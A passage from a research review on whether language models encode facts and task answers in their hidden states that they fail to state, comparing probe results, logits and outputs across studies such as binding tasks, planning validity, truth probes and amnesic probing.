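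This comparison bears directly on explicit context management, since the only change was to state in words something the walk already implied. But the coordinates may have given the models more information than their hidden states contained. The two geometric measures describe how close together neighbors lie on average, so a model could score well while still confusing the positions of individual words. Lepori and colleagues did not test whether the correct answer could be decoded on the trials the models got wrong, a test that Ravulapalli and colleagues did run for the baker's task. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of making a usable map explicit from the benefit of correcting an imperfect one.

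The words' hidden states also matched the grid less closely in the examples of the rule, where the model had to use the map, than in the walk. In the binding study, the probe read the hidden state from which the model computes its answer. Here the structure was clearest at earlier tokens, which the model can draw on only through attention, which carries information between tokens. The problem may lie in that transfer rather than in the last step from hidden state to answer.

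"Inert" is defined causally, but these experiments measured behavior and geometry without altering any hidden states. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) did alter them in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They also improved performance by prompting alone, without describing the grid. Before the real task, they showed the model up to 32 complete demonstrations, each with its own walk, examples and answer. The demonstrations used the same layout as the real task but placed different words on it. On three Qwen3 models and five layouts, accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and then leveled off. Demonstrations with a different layout also helped.

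Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar with three demonstrations, but it failed. Their demonstrations kept every word in the same place. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that this may have let the model copy answers from earlier demonstrations or rule them out, instead of learning to use the map.

Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe that projects each word's hidden state onto a few dimensions, two for an ordinary grid, and uses the distance between two words to predict whether they are neighbors. The probe's accuracy stayed about the same with any number of demonstrations, as did the Dirichlet energy of the words in the walk, so the improvement did not come from a better map. A probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, which means that demonstrations moved the same layout to different directions in the hidden state. In the examples of the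 rule, however, where Lepori and colleagues had found the map degraded, the words lined up with the grid more closely as the number of demonstrations grew.

The researchers then erased the directions that carried the map and measured how much probability the model lost on the correct answer, compared with erasing equally many random directions. The difference was larger with demonstrations than without. This is evidence that the model used the map in the strict sense, and it supports the view that the map contributed less without demonstrations. Matsutani and colleagues describe the use as still partial and say that shortcuts such as elimination account for some of the gain in accuracy. Their results also don't establish that moving the map caused the model to use it, since the two changes occurred together.

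Whether a representation is "inert" therefore depends on the prompt. The same model can rely more or less on a map that is equally decodable, depending on what else is in the context window.

### Models that reason before answering

Lepori and colleagues also gave the harder task to four models that write out their reasoning before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With walks of 1,500 steps, these reasoning models did better than the open models, especially on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt included the coordinates, both Gemini models scored close to 100%. A hint that gave the grid's size and explained that the examples map one position to another also helped, but less.

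The researchers also asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk. The models often recognized a grid of the right size but sometimes missed it. The grading was lenient, since a description that mentioned, say, a 4-by-4 grid passed even if it put every word in the wrong place. So some failures on the harder task probably began with an incomplete map of the grid. Because these models are closed, the researchers can't tell from a failure whether the map was missing or was present but unused.

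Reasoning had mixed effects. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its accuracy, but turning reasoning off sometimes made Gemini 2.5 Flash much more accurate. Lepori and colleagues speculate that without reasoning, Flash relies on its hidden states, which may contain a better map than its written reasoning. All four models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

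### Counting the cases where probe and output disagree

Two studies from 2026 avoid the mismatch in Lu and colleagues' comparison by testing the probe and the model on the same question. They also count how often the probe is right when the model is wrong, and vice versa.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested Qwen3.5 models on planning problems that specify a starting state, a goal and the allowed actions. They asked the models whether a candidate answer to a question about such a problem was valid, and trained a linear probe to predict the answer's validity from the models' hidden states. The figures are averages over model sizes and prompting styles.

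*Structured but Silent*, the study of which capabilities a request calls for, used three labels: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs any processing of information, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. The researchers gave four open models the label definitions and four worked examples, and asked them to label 920 requests. A response counted as correct only if all three labels were right. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B. For both studies, some percentages were calculated by subtraction from the published ones.

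| | Huang and colleagues | *Structured but Silent* |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's accuracy | 66% | 94% |
| Model's accuracy | 50% | 68% |
| Probe right, model wrong | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Probe wrong, model right | 16% | 3.6% |
| Both right | 34% | 64% |
| Both wrong | 18.0% | 2% |
| Probe's accuracy on the model's errors | 64% | 93% |

The share of cases in which only the probe was right is almost the same in the two studies, but the evidence behind it is very different. In the planning study, the models' judgments were no better than chance. A probe that also guessed at random would be right on half of the models' errors, or 25% of all cases. The actual figure is 32%. Huang and colleagues call all of these cases "externalization failures", meaning that the model had the right judgment internally and did not express it, but the probe must have been right by chance in many of them.

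The average also hides large differences between tasks. When the question was how an action changes the state of the problem, the probe was right 88% of the time. Externalization failures, in which the probe was right and the model was wrong, made up 45% of all cases on this task, which is hard to explain by chance. The probe was right only about 58% of the time on two other tasks, identifying facts that must become true in every successful plan and identifying actions that can never become possible. Externalization failures still made up about 30% of cases on both, but chance would produce a similar share if the models were wrong about half the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that models may largely lack the ability to do tasks of this kind, in which case a better prompt could not elicit it.

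An accuracy of 50% on yes/no questions can also mean that a model leans towards one answer. In the study by Villuri and colleagues, the small model that answered YES to every logic question still gave valid conclusions a larger difference between its YES and NO logits than invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, so its output scores contained information about validity that the original threshold missed. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a hypothetical model that always scores one option 0 and the other either −1 or −2. It always picks the first option, but the second option's score reveals which answer is correct. If the planning models also lean towards one answer, some of their externalization failures could be threshold errors.

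Huang and colleagues also tested whether their categories predict which errors extra information would fix. They used a conventional planning program to compute which facts and actions were reachable in each problem, then put the complete list in Qwen3.5-27B's prompt without stating the answer. On questions about reachable facts, accuracy rose from 55% to 70%, while an incomplete list lowered it to 37%. The researchers had predicted that the list would mainly correct errors on items where the probe had also failed, since the model seemed to lack the information there. It corrected 14.3% of those errors and 12.2% of the externalization failures, a difference well within chance. The comparison is imperfect because the categories came from having the model judge answers that the researchers supplied, whereas in this test it had to produce its own. Even so, the categories did not usefully predict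 which errors the list would fix.

In *Structured but Silent*, the probe's accuracy on the model's errors is far above chance, but some of that success may not depend on the model's hidden states. The probe was trained on 1,600 labeled requests, while the model was given four examples, fewer than the eight possible combinations of labels. Some of the labels follow conventions that are easier to learn from many examples. "Find a hotel", for instance, counts as changing nothing even if the user obviously means to book one, and Llama had only a written rule for this. A classifier based on patterns of words and letters, trained on the same 1,600 requests, reached 86% without access to the model, which accounts for 18 of the 26 percentage points between Llama's answers and the probe.

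The remaining eight points may reflect information that is easier to extract from the hidden states. The probe also kept its lead over the text classifiers on requests with misleading wording, which supports this. But the share of requests on which it got all three labels right fell from 94% to 60% in that test, so the probe had relied partly on wording too.

Most of Llama's errors were on one label, whether a request needs outside information. Llama got this label right 79% of the time, compared with 97% for the probe. On whether a request changes something in the world, the two were almost equal, at 98% and 99%. The gap in overall accuracy also appeared in the other three models, ranging from 25 to 38 points. These figures measure how well a model can classify a request when asked. The researchers did not test whether the models use the same information when they choose a tool.

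## Do models know facts from training that they fail to state?

In the tasks covered so far, the prompt contained or implied the right answer. When a model instead gets a fact from its training wrong, showing that it knew the answer requires evidence both that its weights contain the fact and that the model failed to state it.

### Probes for truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model represents as true without telling the probe which answers were right. They wrote each yes/no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A linear probe then gave each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Exactly one version can be true, so they trained the probe to minimize

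[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Without the second term, the probe could meet that condition by assigning everything a probability of 50%.

A probe trained this way splits the versions into two groups without identifying which is true, so the researchers scored it with whichever labeling gave the higher accuracy. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for leaning towards one answer. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers started the prompt with incorrectly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall.

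Several of the datasets used questions about the sentiment or topic of a text in the prompt, so these results are not specifically about remembered facts. The formula also isn't specific to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes later work showing that the probe may instead detect another prominent feature that differs between the two versions.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used labelled data to train probes on a narrower question, whether the answer a model has just written is correct. They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets and found that a probe's performance depends on which token's hidden state it reads. In a reply that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" and continues, the probe works best at "Hartford". On trivia questions, the probe's AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct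 was 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the end of the reply, but for Llama-3-8B-Instruct the gap was small (0.83 and 0.81). A probe trained on one dataset seldom beat the model's own output scores on another, except where both tasks required similar skills, such as recalling facts. This is evidence against a single, general marker of truth in the hidden states.

A probe can identify a wrong answer even if the model does not encode the right one, for instance by detecting that the model is unsure. Orgad and colleagues therefore also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. For some groups of questions, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over the model's default answer. One such group contained questions on which the model usually repeated the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. The probe hardly helped where the model was already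 mostly right. The researchers grouped questions by how often the right answer appeared among the samples, so the large gains come from questions with the most room for improvement. The probe could choose only from the sampled answers, so the test could not reveal a fact that the model never states.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

To compare hidden states with outputs fairly, one needs a definition of knowledge that applies to both. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define it as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a given question, they form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, score all the answers, and compute

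K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A perfect ranking gives K = 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question, but the experiments used one phrasing per question.

The scores can be external or internal. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. The researchers tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal score came from a linear probe that reads the hidden state after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

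In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B is asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
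| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 = 0.375 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probability of generating an answer ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers (all but "BMW") and "Volvo Buses" above none, so it gets three pairs right. The probability of "True" ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, so it gets five right; "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", which does not count. The probe gets all eight right, but it gives even its top answer a probability below one half, so it would reject all six answers if used as a yes/no classifier.

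The full study covered about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. For each question, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each generated 1,000 randomly sampled answers plus a default answer. A language model judged which were correct, and the researchers added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe had a higher average K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For example, if the best external score had a K of 0.5, a 40% advantage would give the probe a K of 0.7.

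A badly placed cut-off explained most of the gap in Villuri and colleagues' logic task, but it can't explain this one, because moving a cut-off doesn't change a ranking. Some of the probe's advantage may come from its training on labeled answers to other questions about the same four relations, since the model received no such training before it was asked whether an answer was "True". The "True" score was also the best external score in every combination, so the models' outputs alone show that they were better at recognizing a correct answer than at producing one.

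For 56% of the questions, all of a model's 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Most surprisingly, for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. The correct examples used to train the probe were all default answers, which may have biased it towards answers the model is likely to give, but that bias would work against an answer the model never gives. However, the researchers added these reference answers to the candidates, and the probe might have favored them because of some other difference from the sampled answers. For example, a reference answer always names a real person or company, and a sampled answer may not.

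Selecting the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the reference answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have reached 32.0%. The samples included a correct answer for 44% of the questions, but the probe scored a wrong answer highest in nearly half of those.

In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for unstated facts in the logits. For Llama-3-8B, the highest-scoring token matched the correct answer on 17.2% of questions, and at least one of the top five matched on 57.9%. The matching rule was loose, since a token only had to share three consecutive characters with the answer. The effect was smaller in a stricter test, which prevented the models from answering "unsure". On questions about the best-known subjects, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6%, and the 70B model's rose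 from 11.2% to 23.0%.

### Stored facts that the question doesn't reach

Calderon and colleagues applied their two behavioral tests, which need no probe, to 2,150 facts and 13 models. They used the Wikipedia passage to test whether a fact is encoded and the four questions to test whether it is known, with eight responses per question. They then checked which facts became known when the model reasoned before answering.

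The strongest models tested, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed the test for knowing a fact on about a quarter to a third of the facts without reasoning, and on 11% to 12% with it. Larger models differed from smaller ones mostly in how many facts they encoded. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but the share that were encoded but not known grew.

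The two tests differ in strictness, which inflates the gap between their results. A model passes the encoding test if it succeeds at either of two tasks, but it has to answer all four questions to pass the other. Comparisons between kinds of fact are more convincing because they apply the same tests to both kinds. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the encoded facts, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones without reasoning but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

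GPT-5 also did worse on questions that reversed the order of the source text, such as asking which band played at the Boardwalk. Its recall rate was 74% on these questions, compared with 83% on questions in the original order. When given four possible answers, none of the 13 models found reversed questions harder than the others. As with the "True" score in the ranking study, the models could recognize answers that they failed to produce.

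For models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps with retrieval, because whether a fact was encoded should have mattered less if the models had been working out the answers from other facts. They also reinterpret hidden knowledge, suggesting that the right prompt may elicit facts that seem accessible only to a probe.

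Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined how reasoning could help when there is nothing to work out. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Although this text contained no useful information, accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Real reasoning helped more, mainly because it brought up related facts. Models may not do this well without prompting. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models recalled more when told to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics, and that further training could improve their recall.

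### Does the probe detect truth or recall?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) raise the main objection to the probing results in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored associations, which is easily mistaken for a sign of truth. If a model has no stored information about a person, it may guess a birthplace, and the guess will look different internally from a remembered fact. But a model may wrongly answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, rather than Honolulu, because he is strongly associated with Chicago. Since that error also draws on a stored association, it can look like a remembered fact internally.

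To test this, Cheang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. For every wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its output probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning it depended on what the model had stored about the subject. They called the other errors unassociated. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

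A probe on Llama's final hidden state separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with only 0.69. For Mistral, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. The probability that Llama gave to its own answer did no better than chance on associated errors (0.49). The researchers had sorted the errors by how heavily they relied on the subject, so a probe that detects such reliance was bound to do badly on the associated group. The experiment was designed to show this, but the sorting also divides the groups more sharply than errors in general. Llama's 0.69 is still above chance, so its hidden states contained some sign of correctness, but it was too weak to rely on.

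Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, and nearly 30% of its errors on the most popular subjects, which people are most likely to ask about.

This objection applies most directly to Orgad and colleagues' error detector, which compares answers to different questions and could succeed by distinguishing recalled answers from guesses. It applies less to the ranking study, which compares only answers to the same question, so knowing whether the model is familiar with the subject doesn't help. A probe could still rank answers by how strongly the model associates them with the subject. It evidently didn't do this in the Volvo example, where it put "BMW" near the bottom, but that is only one question. A proper check would score the probe separately on questions where the model has a strong false association. The objection doesn't apply to Calderon and colleagues' results, because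 they did not use hidden states.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) suggests that the signal probes use depends on how the answer relates to the question for well-established facts, but tends to come from the answer alone for obscure ones.

A probe might also only detect which questions are hard. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using one model's hidden states to predict whether another model would answer correctly. On full test sets, the other model's states were generally about as good as the model's own, but the models also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. When only one model was right, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. Hidden states therefore contain something specific to the model's own factual knowledge. This result is also consistent with Cheang and colleagues'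 account, because whether recall succeeds varies from model to model too.

The objection doesn't apply to the baker's task. Ravulapalli and colleagues point out that recall from training can't explain their results, because the pairs are new in every trial. Their probe also had to identify the correct task, which it couldn't do from a signal that only distinguishes recall from guessing.

### What retrieved text can do

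Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. This is the obvious remedy when a fact is missing from the weights, but it can fail at several steps. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes failing to find the right document, losing the relevant passage when assembling the prompt, and answering wrongly even when the prompt contains the passage. With more passages retrieved, the right one was included more often, but answers got worse beyond a moderate number.

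If a model has stored a fact but has trouble recalling it, a passage containing the answer makes recall unnecessary, but a passage without the answer may also help. *Thinking to Recall* extracted the related facts from a model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning turned off. Accuracy rose by more than it did with meaningless text of the same length. Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal when asked directly, but it could after reading a list of the first nine. Calderon and colleagues' encoding test similarly gives the model a passage about the subject that stops just before the answer. A search that returns the right article could therefore be useful even if it misses the sentence containing the answer.

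False facts have the opposite effect. On the harder of the two question sets in *Thinking to Recall*, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the model's reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. The difference was smaller but remained when comparing answers to the same question. The model had produced these false facts itself, but errors in a retrieved document could plausibly have a similar effect.

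Whether retrieved text prompts recall or prevents it depends partly on the instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model with and without retrieved passages. When told to answer only from the passages, the model was about six percentage points less accurate than when it had none. For example, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team without passages, but replied that it did not have enough information when given passages that lacked the answer. It declined to answer in all 147 trials with true but off-topic passages. The instruction was meant to prevent invention, but it also stopped the model from using facts it could recall. However, retrieval had little to add in this test because the model already knew most of the answers, and the trials without passages necessarily used a different instruction.

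Associated errors are the hardest to detect from the model's internal states. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources, and their results imply that these checks shouldn't depend on the model's confidence. A system that looks things up only when the model seems unsure would skip the question about Obama's birthplace, because the model is about as confident in its wrong answer as in a right one.

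A model can still answer incorrectly when the correct passage is in the prompt, but then it has failed to use information in its context rather than a stored fact. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) traced how information flowed through models that had the relevant evidence in their prompts. When the models answered correctly, they combined the evidence over more steps and connected it more closely to the question. When they failed, the context dominated the answer, and the question had less influence on which part of the context they used.

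## Does a successful probe prove that the model ignored what it knew?

A probe can recover the right answer from a model that gave a wrong one. Two groups working on similar binding tasks disagree about whether this shows that the model had the answer and ignored it. Karim and colleagues argue that it does and offer a mathematical criterion. Ravulapalli and Chadha, who helped establish the probing result, argue that it doesn't.

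### A criterion for unused information

The criterion builds on Karim and colleagues' routing efficiency, η = I(V;Y) / I(V;H), where V is the correct value, Y is the model's choice among the listed values, and H is the final hidden state. They take a low η to mean that the model has the answer but doesn't use it.

Nobody can calculate I(V;H) exactly from a few hundred hidden states, but a probe gives a minimum. The probe f computes its answer f(H) from the hidden state alone, so the answer can't reveal more about V than the hidden state does. Subtracting I(V;Y) from both sides gives

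I(V;H) − I(V;Y) ≥ I(V;f(H)) − I(V;Y)

If the probe's answers contain more information about the correct value than the model's answers do, the right-hand side is positive, so the hidden state must contain information that the model's answers lack. This holds for any probe, even a crude one.

To turn accuracies into information, Karim and colleagues use Fano's inequality. Suppose the correct value is equally likely to be any of M candidates, and a guesser is wrong a fraction ε of the time. The guesses then carry at least

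ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1)

nats of information, where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) and a nat is about 1.44 bits. The first term is the uncertainty before the guess. The other two are the most that can remain after it, namely whether the guess is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other M − 1 values is correct.

In one condition, Qwen2.5-3B picked the correct value from about 50 candidates on 25.5% of trials. With the model's error rate, ε = 0.745, the formula gives 3.91 − 0.57 − 2.90, or about 0.45 nats in the paper's rounding. On the trials where the model chose a wrong candidate, a probe on the final layer was right 73.9% of the time. With the probe's error rate, ε = 0.261, the formula gives 3.91 − 0.57 − 1.02 = 2.32 nats, about five times as much.

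These figures do not yet meet the criterion. Fano's inequality assumes that every value is equally likely to be correct, which the design guarantees over all trials but not over the errors alone. If every error had the same correct value, a probe that always returned that value would be right every time but reveal nothing. Karim and colleagues therefore call 2.32 a proxy, not a formal bound. The figure of 0.45 is a valid lower bound, but the criterion requires an upper bound on what the model's answers reveal.

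Even so, the gap is probably real, though it is harder to say what it means. If most of the model's wrong answers name a competing value that the experimenters drew at random, each of those answers does little more than rule out one candidate for the correct value.

### Every hidden state contains the answer

A deeper problem with the criterion is that I(V;H) is as large as it can be for practically any model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token. For any two prompts, the distance between their hidden states is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only for a vanishingly small set of them. The paper rules out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the two states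 differ. Randomly drawn weights therefore fall outside that small set with probability one, and the paper shows that training by gradient descent does not move them into it.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic and smooth components, whereas real computers round numbers. But the researchers also made billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts that produced the same state.

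In a binding task, the prompt determines the correct value. If the hidden state determines the prompt, it also determines the correct value, so I(V;H) equals ln M, or 3.91 nats for 50 candidates. This is true of a trained model and of the same network with random weights. Routing efficiency divides by this constant, so it measures only the model's answers. An untrained network would have an efficiency near zero, but that wouldn't mean it knew the baker's task and ignored it.

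What people mean by "knew" must therefore be narrower than information in this sense. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in cipher. It contains full information about the enemy's plans, but only for a reader with unlimited computing power. They propose to measure information relative to a chosen family of decoders:

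usable information = (lowest average loss without the data) − (lowest average loss with it)

The loss is −ln of the probability that a decoder gives to the right answer, and the lowest loss is that of the best decoder in the family. If the family contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. With linear decoders only, it is roughly what a linear probe estimates.

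Computation can create usable information, although it cannot create the ordinary kind. Deciphering a message adds no information in principle, but it makes the message much easier to read. A network can likewise make information easier to read from one layer to the next. In Karim and colleagues' condition, a linear probe found the correct value on 8% of the errors at the middle layer and on 74% at the last, although some of that increase may come from attention bringing in information from earlier tokens. A successful linear probe is thus evidence that the model has put the answer into a simple form, which the theorem does not guarantee.

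A probe's results also depend on how researchers train it. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on the same layers of an 8-billion-parameter model and applied them to failed attempts at mathematics problems. In some attempts, one step had put the right answer out of reach, while in others another try would have succeeded. One probe scored the first kind higher in 76% of comparisons, the other in only 40%. This reversal means that neither ordering is a direct readout of the hidden states, but the researchers can't say what caused it because the probes differed in their training labels and several other design choices.

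### Lost before the logits, or only in the choice?

Ravulapalli and Chadha's reply concerns the model's answer, the other side of the comparison. Let Z be the correct task, R the final hidden state, S the logits of the candidate tasks and Ẑ the candidate with the highest logit. H stands for entropy, so H(Z|R) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once we know R.

The model computes S from R, so anyone who knows R can work out S, and learning S as well would not help. Hence H(Z|R) = H(Z|R,S). Extra knowledge can't increase average uncertainty, so H(Z|R,S) ≤ H(Z|S). The same two steps apply to Ẑ, which is computed from S, and together they give

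H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z|Ẑ)

The first gap is the information lost when the model turns its hidden state into logits, and the second is the information lost when it picks the highest logit. Karim and colleagues' difference, I(V;H) − I(V;Y), is the sum of the two. A probe that beats the model's answers shows that the sum is positive, but not where the loss occurs. Some loss at the second step is hard to avoid, because a single answer doesn't show how close the second-highest logit was.

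Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with the two-option model from the earlier discussion of yes/no planning questions. The correct answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the hidden state equals the correct answer.

| Correct answer | Hidden state | Logits for 0 and 1 | Model's answer | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, −1 | 0 | 1 |

This model always answers 0 and is wrong half of the time, and a probe is right on every error. Because the model's answers never vary, they contain no information about the correct answer, and η is zero. By the criterion, this is the greatest possible waste of information. But the second logit is −2 or −1 depending on the correct answer, so the logits still contain all the information needed to identify it. Adding 1.5 to that logit would make the model right every time, without anyone looking at its hidden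 state. The information affected the model's scores but never its choice, so whether the model "ignored" it depends on whether the scores or the choice count as its output.

The example also shows why it is risky to look only at errors. All the errors have the same correct answer, so a "probe" that always returned 1 without reading the hidden state would be right on every one. More generally, when there are only two candidates, the right answer on any error is the one the model didn't choose. Inverting the model's choice therefore gives the right answer on every error, and a probe can't do better.

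Selection is a much greater concern for yes/no questions, because its effect shrinks quickly with more candidates. If a model wrongly names one of eight listed tasks, a random guess among the remaining seven is right 14.3% of the time, up from 12.5% among all eight. That increase is far too small to explain the 32% accuracy that probes averaged on errors in the binding study.

### Comparing the hidden state with the logits

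The chain of inequalities suggests a fairer test, which is to compare a good decoder of the hidden state with a good decoder of the logits on the same trials. If the logits have lost information, the hidden-state decoder should do better. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this test on Pythia-1.4B at an early and a late stage of training, in their experiment with six pairs and changed wordings. Both decoders were logistic regressions over the 25 candidate words. They were compared by average loss, and a positive difference means that the hidden-state decoder did better.

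| Trials | Number of trials | Difference in loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late stage, errors | 193 | −0.007 | −0.179 to 0.162 |
| Late stage, all trials | 250 | 0.096 | −0.051 to 0.238 |
| Early stage, errors | 232 | −1.811 | −2.053 to −1.564 |

Ravulapalli and Chadha detected no advantage for the hidden state at the late stage. They conclude that the difference between the probe and the model's answers does not establish a loss between hidden state and logits. That conclusion is fair, but the result is also poor evidence that no such loss exists, because the decoders had 20 training examples per word and the intervals do not account for variation across wordings or training runs of the model.

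The early result shows how unreliable the fitted decoders are. With ideal decoders, the difference could not be below zero, because all the information in the logits comes from the hidden state. It probably fell below zero because the hidden state is a much longer vector than the list of 25 logits, so a decoder trained on few examples fits more chance patterns in it.

On the late errors, the hidden-state decoder did no better than a random choice among the listed tasks, and the logit decoder, at 18%, did hardly better. Neither decoder recovered the pairing to any useful extent, so we can't tell from their tie whether the logits lose information that a better probe would find. Elsewhere in the same study, a probe on this model's final hidden state reached 2.3 times the random-choice baseline, so repeating the comparison under those conditions would be more informative.

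The comparison also starts at the final hidden state, while the binding study's probes read earlier layers. In Pythia-1.4B, the best layer's probe was about 32 percentage points more accurate than the final layer's by the end of training. Some of what a probe reads in the middle layers may therefore become harder to read before the model computes any logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that this doesn't mean the information has disappeared.

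Other results in their study fit the view that logits often retain what the probe finds. When six models followed a variable through short Python programs, the probe never did better than the model's own logits, and the value it recovered was the model's second choice in 29% to 41% of cases. In a separate set of 272 errors from Pythia-1.4B, the probe was right on 225. On 78 of those, the model had given the correct task a probability of at least one-sixth, the share it would get from an even split. The other 147, where the correct task got less, look like the clearest cases of ignored information, but the two-option model also gave the right answer a low score even though its logits were complete.

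A more direct test would measure what the hidden state adds to the logits. *Conditional probing* (2021) shows how to measure usable information beyond a baseline, which here would be the logits. The researchers would train one decoder on the logits alone and another on both the logits and the hidden state, then compare their performance. If the second did clearly better on new trials, that would mean the hidden state contains usable information that decoders of the same kind can't get from the logits.

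### Removing the information

Even a clear advantage for the hidden state would not show that later layers use the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, groups this difficulty with others under "the probe causality problem". Amnesic probing directly tests whether the model uses the information by deleting it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied the method to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from the model's hidden states, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered hidden states.

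Deleting many directions from a hidden state damages it regardless of what information those directions carry, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. In a second control, they gave the deleted property back to the model explicitly and retrained its last stage. If accuracy recovered, the deletion had removed little besides that property. Before any deletion, the model predicted 94% of the words correctly.

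| Property | Probe's accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
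| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

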